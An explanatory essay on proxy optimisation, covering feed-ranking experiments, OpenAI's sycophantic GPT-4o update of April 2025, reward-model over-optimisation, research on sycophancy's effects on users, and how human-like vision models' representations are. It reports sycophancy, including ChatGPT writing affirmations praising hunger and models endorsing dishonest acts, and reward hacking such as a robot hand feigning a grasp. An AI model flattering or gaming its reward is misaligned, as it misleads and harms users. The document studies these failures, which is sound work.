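During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from George Washington University, reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and feelings about the other party did not detectably change.

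One possible reason is that switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, some for the better and some for the worse. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one thing. They gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that used a language model to detect political posts expressing hostility to the other party, support for political violence or similar attitudes. After three days without changes, the extension moved such posts down the feed for some users and inserted more of them for others for a week, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

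Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those shown fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group, and those shown more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American society. Anger, measured inside the feed, moved about five points out of 100 in the expected direction, but the survey after the experiment detected no effect on emotions. The shifts in warmth are small and the margins of error wide (from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group). The final survey came only a day after the experiment, so the study provides little evidence about lasting change.

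The largest recent experiment on X complicates the result from Meta's platforms. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, it made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the ranking off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. The ranking had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. A study that only switches ranking off, as the 2020 one did, could therefore miss an effect that had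 already happened. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

These experiments give good evidence that ranking changes what people see and how they feel while reading it. They give some evidence that ranking can shift opinions on current issues, and much weaker evidence that it changes deeper loyalties. None of them could detect the effect that most worried Facebook's researchers, a change in what people write, because each experiment changed only its own volunteers' feeds while publishers and parties kept writing for everyone else.

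### Repairs and what they cost

Platforms now collect some stated preferences. Meta lets users press "Show more" or "Show less" to temporarily raise or lower the score of similar posts, and lets them choose how strongly it demotes low-quality content. But few people use such controls or answer surveys, so engagement still supplies most of the data. One of the main predictions in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* is how long a user will look at a post. Mosseri told CNN in 2018 that Facebook was slightly overvaluing the time people spent on it.

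Moving hostile posts down seems to reduce people's use of a platform, though not by much. The 2024 version of Piccardi and colleagues' study found no significant change in visits, likes or reposts. ScienceBlog reports that in the later journal version, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, but engaged slightly more often with the posts they saw. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that ranked tweets by users' answers and used hostility only to break ties. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side, but a simulation cannot measure how much time they would have spent reading.

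Another proposal is to rank posts higher when people who usually disagree with each other both approve of them. X already chooses its Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts, in roughly this way. Ranking a whole feed like this could reduce the number of likes. Suppose two parties are the same size, and 60% of one party and nobody in the other would like a certain post, while 25% of each would like a second one. The first post would get likes from 30% of users and the second from 25%, so a platform that showed the second instead would get a sixth fewer likes.

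## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

Facebook's score selected among posts that people had written, but training a chatbot on users' approval changes what the chatbot writes. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means that a model agrees with, praises or sides with its users too much.

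In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations in praise of hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

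### How OpenAI trained the update

Training a chatbot from human approval usually goes like this:

1. Developers train a base model to continue text, using a very large collection of writing.
2. They train it further on good answers, written by people or by existing models.
3. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices.
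4. The chatbot answers new prompts, and reinforcement learning trains it on the reward model's scores.

OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

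How much this matters depends on the weights. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If thumbs carry 20% of the weight, the frank answer wins:

frank: 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88
flattering: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74

With 40% of the weight on approval, the flattering answer scores 0.78 and the other answer 0.76. Two changes that each shift 20% of the weight to approval would therefore look harmless when tested separately but produce flattery when combined.

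OpenAI thinks something similar happened. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and published no weights. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, from 29 April, said only that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

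### Why the tests missed it

Before a launch, OpenAI runs offline tests, in which a model answers fixed sets of questions, and then a live A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version. The offline results for the April update generally looked good, and the users in the live test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said it "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company had published guidelines against flattery by its models.

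OpenAI trusted good test results over a few people's unease about the update, and later called this the wrong decision. The live test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. This made it a poor check on the update, because a model that had learnt to win approval would probably do well on it.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was drift in the strict sense, since an earlier version had served OpenAI's intentions better, but without a sycophancy test the company could not say how much more sycophantic the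 model had become.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also said it would let some users opt in to an early trial, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Letting testers' impressions block a launch is probably the most useful of these changes, because it does not depend on anyone choosing the right measurement beforehand.

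### The over-optimisation curve

A reward model only approximates people's judgement, so training can keep raising the score it gives after the answers have stopped improving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then selected or trained for answers that scored well on a small model, and checked how the large one scored the same answers.

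The simplest way to optimise for a reward model's score is to have a chatbot write *n* answers to a prompt and keep the highest-scoring one. This changes the answers users see without changing the chatbot, and a larger *n* changes them more.

Gao and colleagues measured the size of this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For each answer the new system gives, work out how many times likelier that answer is than it was under the starting model. Take the natural logarithm of that number, then average over the new system's answers. If nothing has changed, the result is zero. If a model used to give a plain answer half the time and a flattering one the other half, and now always flatters, its answer has become twice as likely and the KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. For picking the best of *n*, the formula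 is

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

which comes to about 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that true quality, meaning the large model's score, followed a simple curve:

true quality = *d*(α − β*d*)

Quality counts as 0 at the start. The constant α sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. With α = 1 and β = 0.1:

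| *d* | True quality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

Quality peaks at *d* = 5, falls back to its starting level at *d* = 10 and then drops below it, while the small reward model's score keeps rising.

These values of α and β are only for illustration. Reaching *d* = 5 by picking the best answer would take about 200 billion answers to every question, whereas the experiments stopped at 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. True quality still rose and then fell within that range. The researchers chose the formula using at most 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a slightly different curve, *d*(α − β ln *d*), which also rises and then falls.

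The homework formula used earlier to illustrate Goodhart's law has the same form, with α = 1 and β = 0.25. Gao and colleagues think the cause is also the same, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra words no longer help.

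Making the small reward models larger, or training them on more of the large model's verdicts, reduced the problem. A common safeguard, which penalises the chatbot for moving away from its starting model, worked no better than stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found nearly the same curve in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the 2022 experiments as its closest empirical forerunner, but notes that they gave no clear law for how the amount of comparison data affects the result.

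The curve explains only part of what happened to ChatGPT. It describes a reward model that stops predicting approval, but people in OpenAI's live test did approve of the new version. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out a second gap, between what people approve of and what they want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Measuring this second gap requires studies of people.

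### How flattering advice affects people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, columnists and Reddit users endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature.

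These rates count only answers that took a clear side, which on the advice questions was a median of 885 out of 3,027 per model. According to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the tests used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came out before the update that OpenAI withdrew, so the April update seems to have worsened a tendency that was already common.

The flattery was often hard to spot. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that this was unconventional but seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Participants in the experiments described flattering and critical chatbots as objective about equally often.

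The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a supportive or critical chatbot for eight rounds. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising. The table gives the supportive group's average minus the critical group's.

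| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, they apologised or admitted fault 75% of the time after critical replies and 50% after supportive ones. Yet they rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more willing to come back for similar advice after supportive replies. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not protect them from its influence.

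The experiments' main weakness is the comparison group. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the results combine the effects of flattery and criticism. The 1.04-point difference in people's sense of being right could, for example, reflect a 0.3-point rise from support and a 0.74-point fall from criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. The critical reply matched the Reddit verdict in the imagined disputes, but nobody knew who had been at fault in the live chats, so feeling more in the right there was not necessarily a mistake. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately after one reply or conversation, not what they later did.

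Another dispute concerns which people the models should be compared with. In July 2026 *Science* printed a letter about the study from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who called sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences, according to Simanaitis Says (2026). In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accepted that the right benchmark depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the matter, and they left open whether close friends would be more supportive than strangers or less.

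### Ratings of conversations that weakened people's judgement

Experiments can show that flattery changes people's minds, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where both lead authors worked. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand their moral judgements over to the AI, or act against their own values. Language models rated each conversation's risk as none, mild, moderate or severe.

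Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those on software. False beliefs usually took hold because the model endorsed what users already thought, and seldom because it made things up. For example, it might agree with a user who believed someone was spying on them.

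To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The ratings reflected harm only when users noticed it. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Approval was well below average when the chat showed that users had acted against their values, for example when they sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me".

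This is direct evidence about the kind of data OpenAI used, but it doesn't show that training on such data must produce flattery. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude generate 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw harmful answers, such as a direct verdict when a user asks the model to make a moral judgement for them. Claude then produced 32 answers to each, and the reward model chose the best. Its choices did not change the rate of harmful answers much, so it neither shared the bias in the thumbs data nor corrected for it.

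The study's ratings came from people who press a feedback button, who are not typical users. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same person would have rated a franker one. The AI that graded the conversations came within one level of human graders more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so it could still have graded many mild cases as moderate. The researchers also saw each conversation on its own and could rarely tell what people did afterward.

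### Telling flattery from tact

Some agreement is welcome, because users are often right and a person who asks for comfort after a bereavement does not need a list of mistakes. People may also understand their own interests better than a researcher who reads their chats. Sharma and colleagues accept that users may want to defer to an AI, and that deferring to someone else's judgement isn't harmful in itself.

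Sycophancy is easiest to test on factual questions. Researchers ask a question with a known answer, have the user insist on a wrong one, and see whether the model gives way. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers. Of these, 44 covered models openly giving way on facts, and only one covered subtler deference to a user's ability, such as quietly lowering the standard for their work.

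When the answer is uncertain, a user's opinion may still be evidence. Ye and colleagues describe a method from Atwell and colleagues that compares how much a model changes its estimate with how much an ideal reasoner would, given the same evidence. Suppose a model gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, and users are twice as likely to make such a claim when it is true as when it is false. After a user makes the claim, the odds should go from 30:70 to 60:70, a probability of about 46%. A model that moves to 80% has gone 34 percentage points too far. This method defines excess precisely, but someone still has to decide how reliable the user is.

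In their first experiment on personal advice, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of replies separately from their verdict on whether the person was in the right. Some replies sounded like a close friend and others like a machine. Warmth made no detectable difference to how right people felt or whether they would apologise, but the verdict made a large difference. A chatbot could therefore tell someone kindly that they were in the wrong. Other work that Ye and colleagues review suggests that this is harder to achieve in training, because models trained to be warm and empathetic also become much more sycophantic.

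Another approach is to ask users whether they regret what they did, which lets them judge by their own values. This catches cases such as a message someone wishes they had not sent, but it misses people who still believe in an imaginary conspiracy. In the Claude study, most users who appeared to act on false beliefs expressed no regret.

Experts disagree about where tact ends and sycophancy begins. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 of them, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI. They broadly agreed that open flattery and slanting an answer towards a user's opinion, even subtly, count as sycophancy. They were divided over a gentle tone, softened feedback and avoiding criticism.

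### How models score

Sycophancy scores depend on how a test defines sycophancy. SycEval, which checks whether models abandon correct answers when users object, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered. ELEPHANT, which compares models' personal advice with people's, ranked Gemini the least sycophantic. Both results could be right, since a model may give way on facts and still be frank about someone's behaviour.

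OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. On the ELEPHANT benchmark, GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic when people asked for open-ended or personal advice. Developers have since replaced the models in these comparisons, so the scores are a poor guide to how the newest models behave.

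## Image classifiers that became more accurate and less like human vision

Naming the object in a photo is easier to score than giving good advice, because most photos have a right answer. Neural networks got steadily better at this task during the 2010s and eventually rivalled people. In 2022, however, researchers at Brown University reported that the most accurate networks relied on parts of the picture that people did not consider important. Training had rewarded correct labels regardless of whether the networks used the same features as people.

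Most of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos in 1,000 categories. A network's accuracy is the share of new photos for which its first guess matches the label.

### Three ways to compare a network with a person

One method compares maps of which parts of an image matter to people and to a classifier. In a game called ClickMe, players mark the parts of a photo that they think identify the object, and a partner network classifies the object from those parts alone. Researchers average the players' choices to make the human map. For the classifier being tested, they calculate how much a small change in each pixel would affect its output. They then rank the pixels in both maps and measure how well the rankings correlate.

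Odd-one-out judgements test how people and networks group things. People see three images and pick the one that fits least. A network turns each image into a representation, and researchers take the two images with the most similar representations and count the third as the network's choice. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because their representations depend more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

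Researchers can also check whether a network and a person make mistakes on the same images. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will, by chance, be both right or both wrong on 68% of images (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the real figure is 84%, their error consistency is

(0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A score of 0 is what chance would produce, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images.

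### Accuracy rose and likeness fell

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks with the ClickMe maps. It gives each network's score as a percentage of 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. The best match, DenseNet121, scored 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, likeness to the human maps fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, ConvNext, labelled 85.8% of photos correctly but scored only 22% for likeness, the same as BagNet33, which labelled 63% correctly. Half of the networks matched the human maps no better than a single average of all those maps, which tends to mark the centre of the picture.

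A timed experiment gave a similar result. The team showed 199 people photos with only some of the important parts visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. BagNet33 came closest to people in how its accuracy improved as more of the photo became visible.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), a later paper from the same laboratory, reviews how well networks predict the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. Predictions improved as networks approached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when the best explained roughly half of the variation in monkey neurons, but got worse as accuracy rose further. Linsley and colleagues also tested hundreds of networks from a public library. Of these, 111 were about as accurate as people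 and four were more accurate, but one of those four, released in 2023, predicted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

Some of the extra accuracy may not reflect better vision. Fel and colleagues warned that ImageNet contains wrong labels and shortcuts, such as backgrounds that reveal what the object is. A network that exploits them will score higher and be less like human vision, and it may fail on photos without those clues.

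The trade-off is also avoidable. Fel and colleagues added a second term to the training score that penalised a network for differences between its map and the human one. This raised the similarity between one vision transformer's maps and the human maps from 28.7% to 72.6%, and improved the network's accuracy by 4%.

Other measures give more encouraging results. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that networks' errors had become more like people's as accuracy improved. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* found that recent models matched or beat human accuracy and also came closer to the pattern of human responses at group level.

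Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including recent commercial ones, on 80 silhouettes that ten people had tried to identify. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Only four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, had as much error consistency with people as people have with each other. The median for the other 30 was 78% of that level. Accurate models can make human-like errors, but accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether they do.

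The drift occurred across successive generations of networks, not within any single network. The evidence for it is strongest for importance maps and monkey neurons, and much less clear for errors.

### Why machines might arrive at human concepts

There are also reasons to expect AI systems to end up with concepts like ours, an idea the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference far away, so a short summary is enough to predict its wider effects. For example, an engineer can predict how hard a gas pushes on a piston from its temperature, volume and amount, without tracking any molecules. According to the hypothesis, everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind, and very different learners will find roughly the same ones because the world determines which summaries work.

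Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a related claim about neural networks. They argue that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality, which they compare to the ideal forms behind appearances in Plato's philosophy. They give three reasons:

- The more tasks a network must do well, the fewer representations will serve for all of them.
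- Larger networks can express more possible solutions, so they are more likely to find the best one, if there is one.
- Networks favour simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly, which discourages needlessly different ways of reaching the same answer.

They also derive the result for an idealised world. Some networks learn by telling pairs of observations that occur together from random pairs. With perfect training, the similarity such a network assigns to observations *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

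ln [P(*a* and *b* together) ÷ (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

If dogs and leads each appear in 10% of scenes, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they appear together in 5%, their similarity is ln 5, or about 1.6. A network trained on photos and another trained on captions would reach the same figure if photos and captions both recorded everything in the scene. Huh and colleagues accept that real photos and captions do not. For example, a description of a sunset leaves something out, and the statement "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in a photo.

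For evidence, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that could do more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model, and measured the overlap. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the overlap score reached only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

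### Testing the Platonic hypothesis

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can make networks look alike. Wider networks have more numbers in each representation, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

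To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that images no longer matched their captions, and recorded the score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded. They then counted only similarity above that threshold. If the real score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

After correction, the evidence for convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. For one common measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other but not on the distances between them.

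Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question even that. In a pool of only 1,024 images, two models may share nearest neighbours because the pool contains nothing closer. When the team enlarged the pool to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a photo of a car, the nearest neighbour might now be another car in the same pose for the vision model, and a caption about the same make for the language model. Overlap stayed stable when the team counted the nearest 1% of the pool instead of the nearest ten items. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

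*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, because comparing ten neighbours is a stricter test when the pool is larger. That is true, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the same test. The reply therefore weakens the comparison between 0.135 and 0.008 more than it weakens the finding that images and text produce different fine structure.

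*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds a philosophical objection, arguing that correlations cannot settle what a representation stands for. If a pattern appears in a network for horses and also for cows on a dark night, it could mean "horse" and sometimes be mistaken, or it could mean "horse or dimly lit cow" and always be correct. Two networks could share this pattern without either having the human concept of a horse. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about what the networks are supposed to be converging to.

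### Agreeing with each other but not with people

Even if networks really do converge with one another, they won't necessarily converge on human concepts. The fox, starfish and cat are a small example. Most vision models give the same answer, and it differs from the one most people give.

Mahner and Lam (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the similarities between objects in each of 162 models into a small number of dimensions, then checked which dimensions reappeared in other models. The shared dimensions were easier for people to interpret and had more to do with concepts than with low-level visual properties. Models with more shared dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76.

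This is good evidence that networks partly converge in a human direction. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) supports this, finding that vision models that better match human brain scans also resemble each other more. But when Mahner and Lam used only the shared half of each model's dimensions, they predicted 42% of people's choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Much of what the models have in common therefore helps little in predicting how people group objects.

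Huh and colleagues also caution that developers often set out to imitate human performance, so any resemblance to people may partly reflect what developers chose to build. Systems built for narrow purposes might not converge at all.

### Retraining networks on human similarity judgements

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried to build more of the structure of human visual representations directly into networks. Their models were better at close comparisons, such as between dog breeds, than at broad ones. One network placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

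The team began with THINGS, a public set of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. These choices cover only 1,854 images. Lampinen and Greff, who worked on the study, explain that large models trained directly on so few images would memorise them and forget earlier skills. The team therefore worked in three steps.

**Training a teacher.** They took SigLIP, a model trained on images with accompanying text, and left its internal numbers alone. They trained only a simple transformation of its output, x′ = Wx + b, where x is an image's representation and training chooses W and b. A penalty kept W from rearranging close neighbours. The transformed similarities give a probability for each possible pair:

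P(fox and cat belong together) = e^*s*(fox, cat) ÷ [e^*s*(fox, cat) + e^*s*(fox, starfish) + e^*s*(cat, starfish)]

If the similarities *s* are 2, 0 and 0, the probability is 7.39 ÷ 9.39, or about 79%. The team trained the teacher to match people's most likely choice for each triplet and estimates of how divided they would be. The teacher's agreement with people's choices rose from 44.24% to 61.7%. The highest achievable score is about 66.67%, because people disagree among themselves.

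The teacher sorted ImageNet's photos into 500 clusters. The team drew 10 million triplets, each with two photos from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher assigned probabilities to the three possible pairs. The team called the resulting dataset of judgements AligNet.

They then trained several other vision models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the difference. Another penalty kept each student's internal numbers close to their starting values, to preserve what it had already learned.

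To test the retrained models, the team collected new judgements from 473 people. On triplets from three broadly different categories, the original models matched the majority choice 36% to 57% of the time, and the retrained ones 66% to 69%. An individual person matched the majority of the others 62% of the time, so the retrained models gave the typical answer more often than one person does. On finer distinctions within a category, the retrained models scored 59% to 63%, just below the human figure of 66%.

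The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. For broad comparisons, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose to about 0.5, from between −0.01 and 0.18.

Performance on ordinary vision tasks mostly improved. When models had to learn categories from a single example of each, accuracy rose for 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and one model became 2.7 times as accurate on a set of pet photos. All the models improved on tests where the test images came from different subgroups than the training images, such as other kinds of animal. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photos that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

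These results are strong, but the new human judgements used photos from ImageNet, which also supplied the students' training triplets. Success at odd-one-out judgements may also not carry over to other kinds of perception. In Athreya and Malladi's tests, model rankings on different grouping tasks correlated at only 0.15 to 0.62. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that similarity depends on context, that people and cultures may judge it differently, and that copying human judgement too closely would copy its mistakes.

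### Does human-like perception matter for human-like values?

None of these studies tested values, and their results may not extend to values. Almost any observer would find the concept "tree" useful because of what the world is like, but "betrayal" depends on how people think and what they expect of each other. A system that deals with people might still need the concept of betrayal, because people behave differently when they feel betrayed.

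A model can also have a concept without aiming at what the concept describes. The online post *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* argues that a model trained to predict people will learn the test they use to recognise a tree, including that a convincing fake passes it, but has less reason to learn what a tree is. If developers then reward the model for whatever passes the test, it may produce fakes. The post makes the same argument about values. The flattering chatbot fits this argument well, since it learned what people approve of rather than what serves them. One commenter replied that the ordinary human test might be good enough if nobody optimises for it too hard, which the over-optimisation curve also suggests.

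Human-like perception could still help people check what a system is doing. Across six vision models, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found no correlation between a model's performance and how well people could understand its features. Their understanding depended more on whether the model grouped things into the same broad categories as people do. Human-like perception would help less if a system needed concepts that people lack, which some chess and Go programs seem to have.

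## Chess and Go programs with concepts that people lack

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, suspected that neural networks become easier to understand as they approach human skill and harder to understand once they pass it. Evan Hubinger described this conjecture in a forum post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). He wrote it after long exchanges with Olah but presented it as his own interpretation. On this account, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled versions instead. More capable networks have clearer concepts. Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected the trend to reverse around human level, as networks began using concepts that were equally clear but alien to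 people.

Hubinger doubted the last step. He thought the decline might only reflect the limits of an unaided person, and that an overseer with enough help might keep up.

Chess and Go are good places to look for concepts that programs have and people lack. Programs overtook the best human players at chess in the 1990s and at Go in 2016, and people have spent centuries naming the ideas they use in these games.

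### Finding a human concept in a chess program

A chess player who still has both bishops has the "bishop pair", usually a small advantage because one bishop covers the light squares and the other the dark ones. To find out whether a network represents the bishop pair, researchers can train a probe:

1. They collect many positions, half of them with a bishop pair for the side to move, and label each position 1 or 0.
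2. They run each position through the network and record the numbers *z* that one of its layers produces. (A network works in layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before.)
3. They leave the network alone and train only the probe, which weights these numbers, adds them up and turns the total into a probability.
4. They test the probe on new positions.

The formula is

P(bishop pair) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*))

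where training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A probe that guesses will be right half the time. By repeating the procedure for every layer, and for copies of the network saved during training, researchers can see where and when a concept becomes readable.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It combines a network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search that explores where those moves lead. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for more than 100 human concepts in the network and found many of them, although it had never seen a human game. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that the bishop pair was clearest in the middle to late layers, very late in training.

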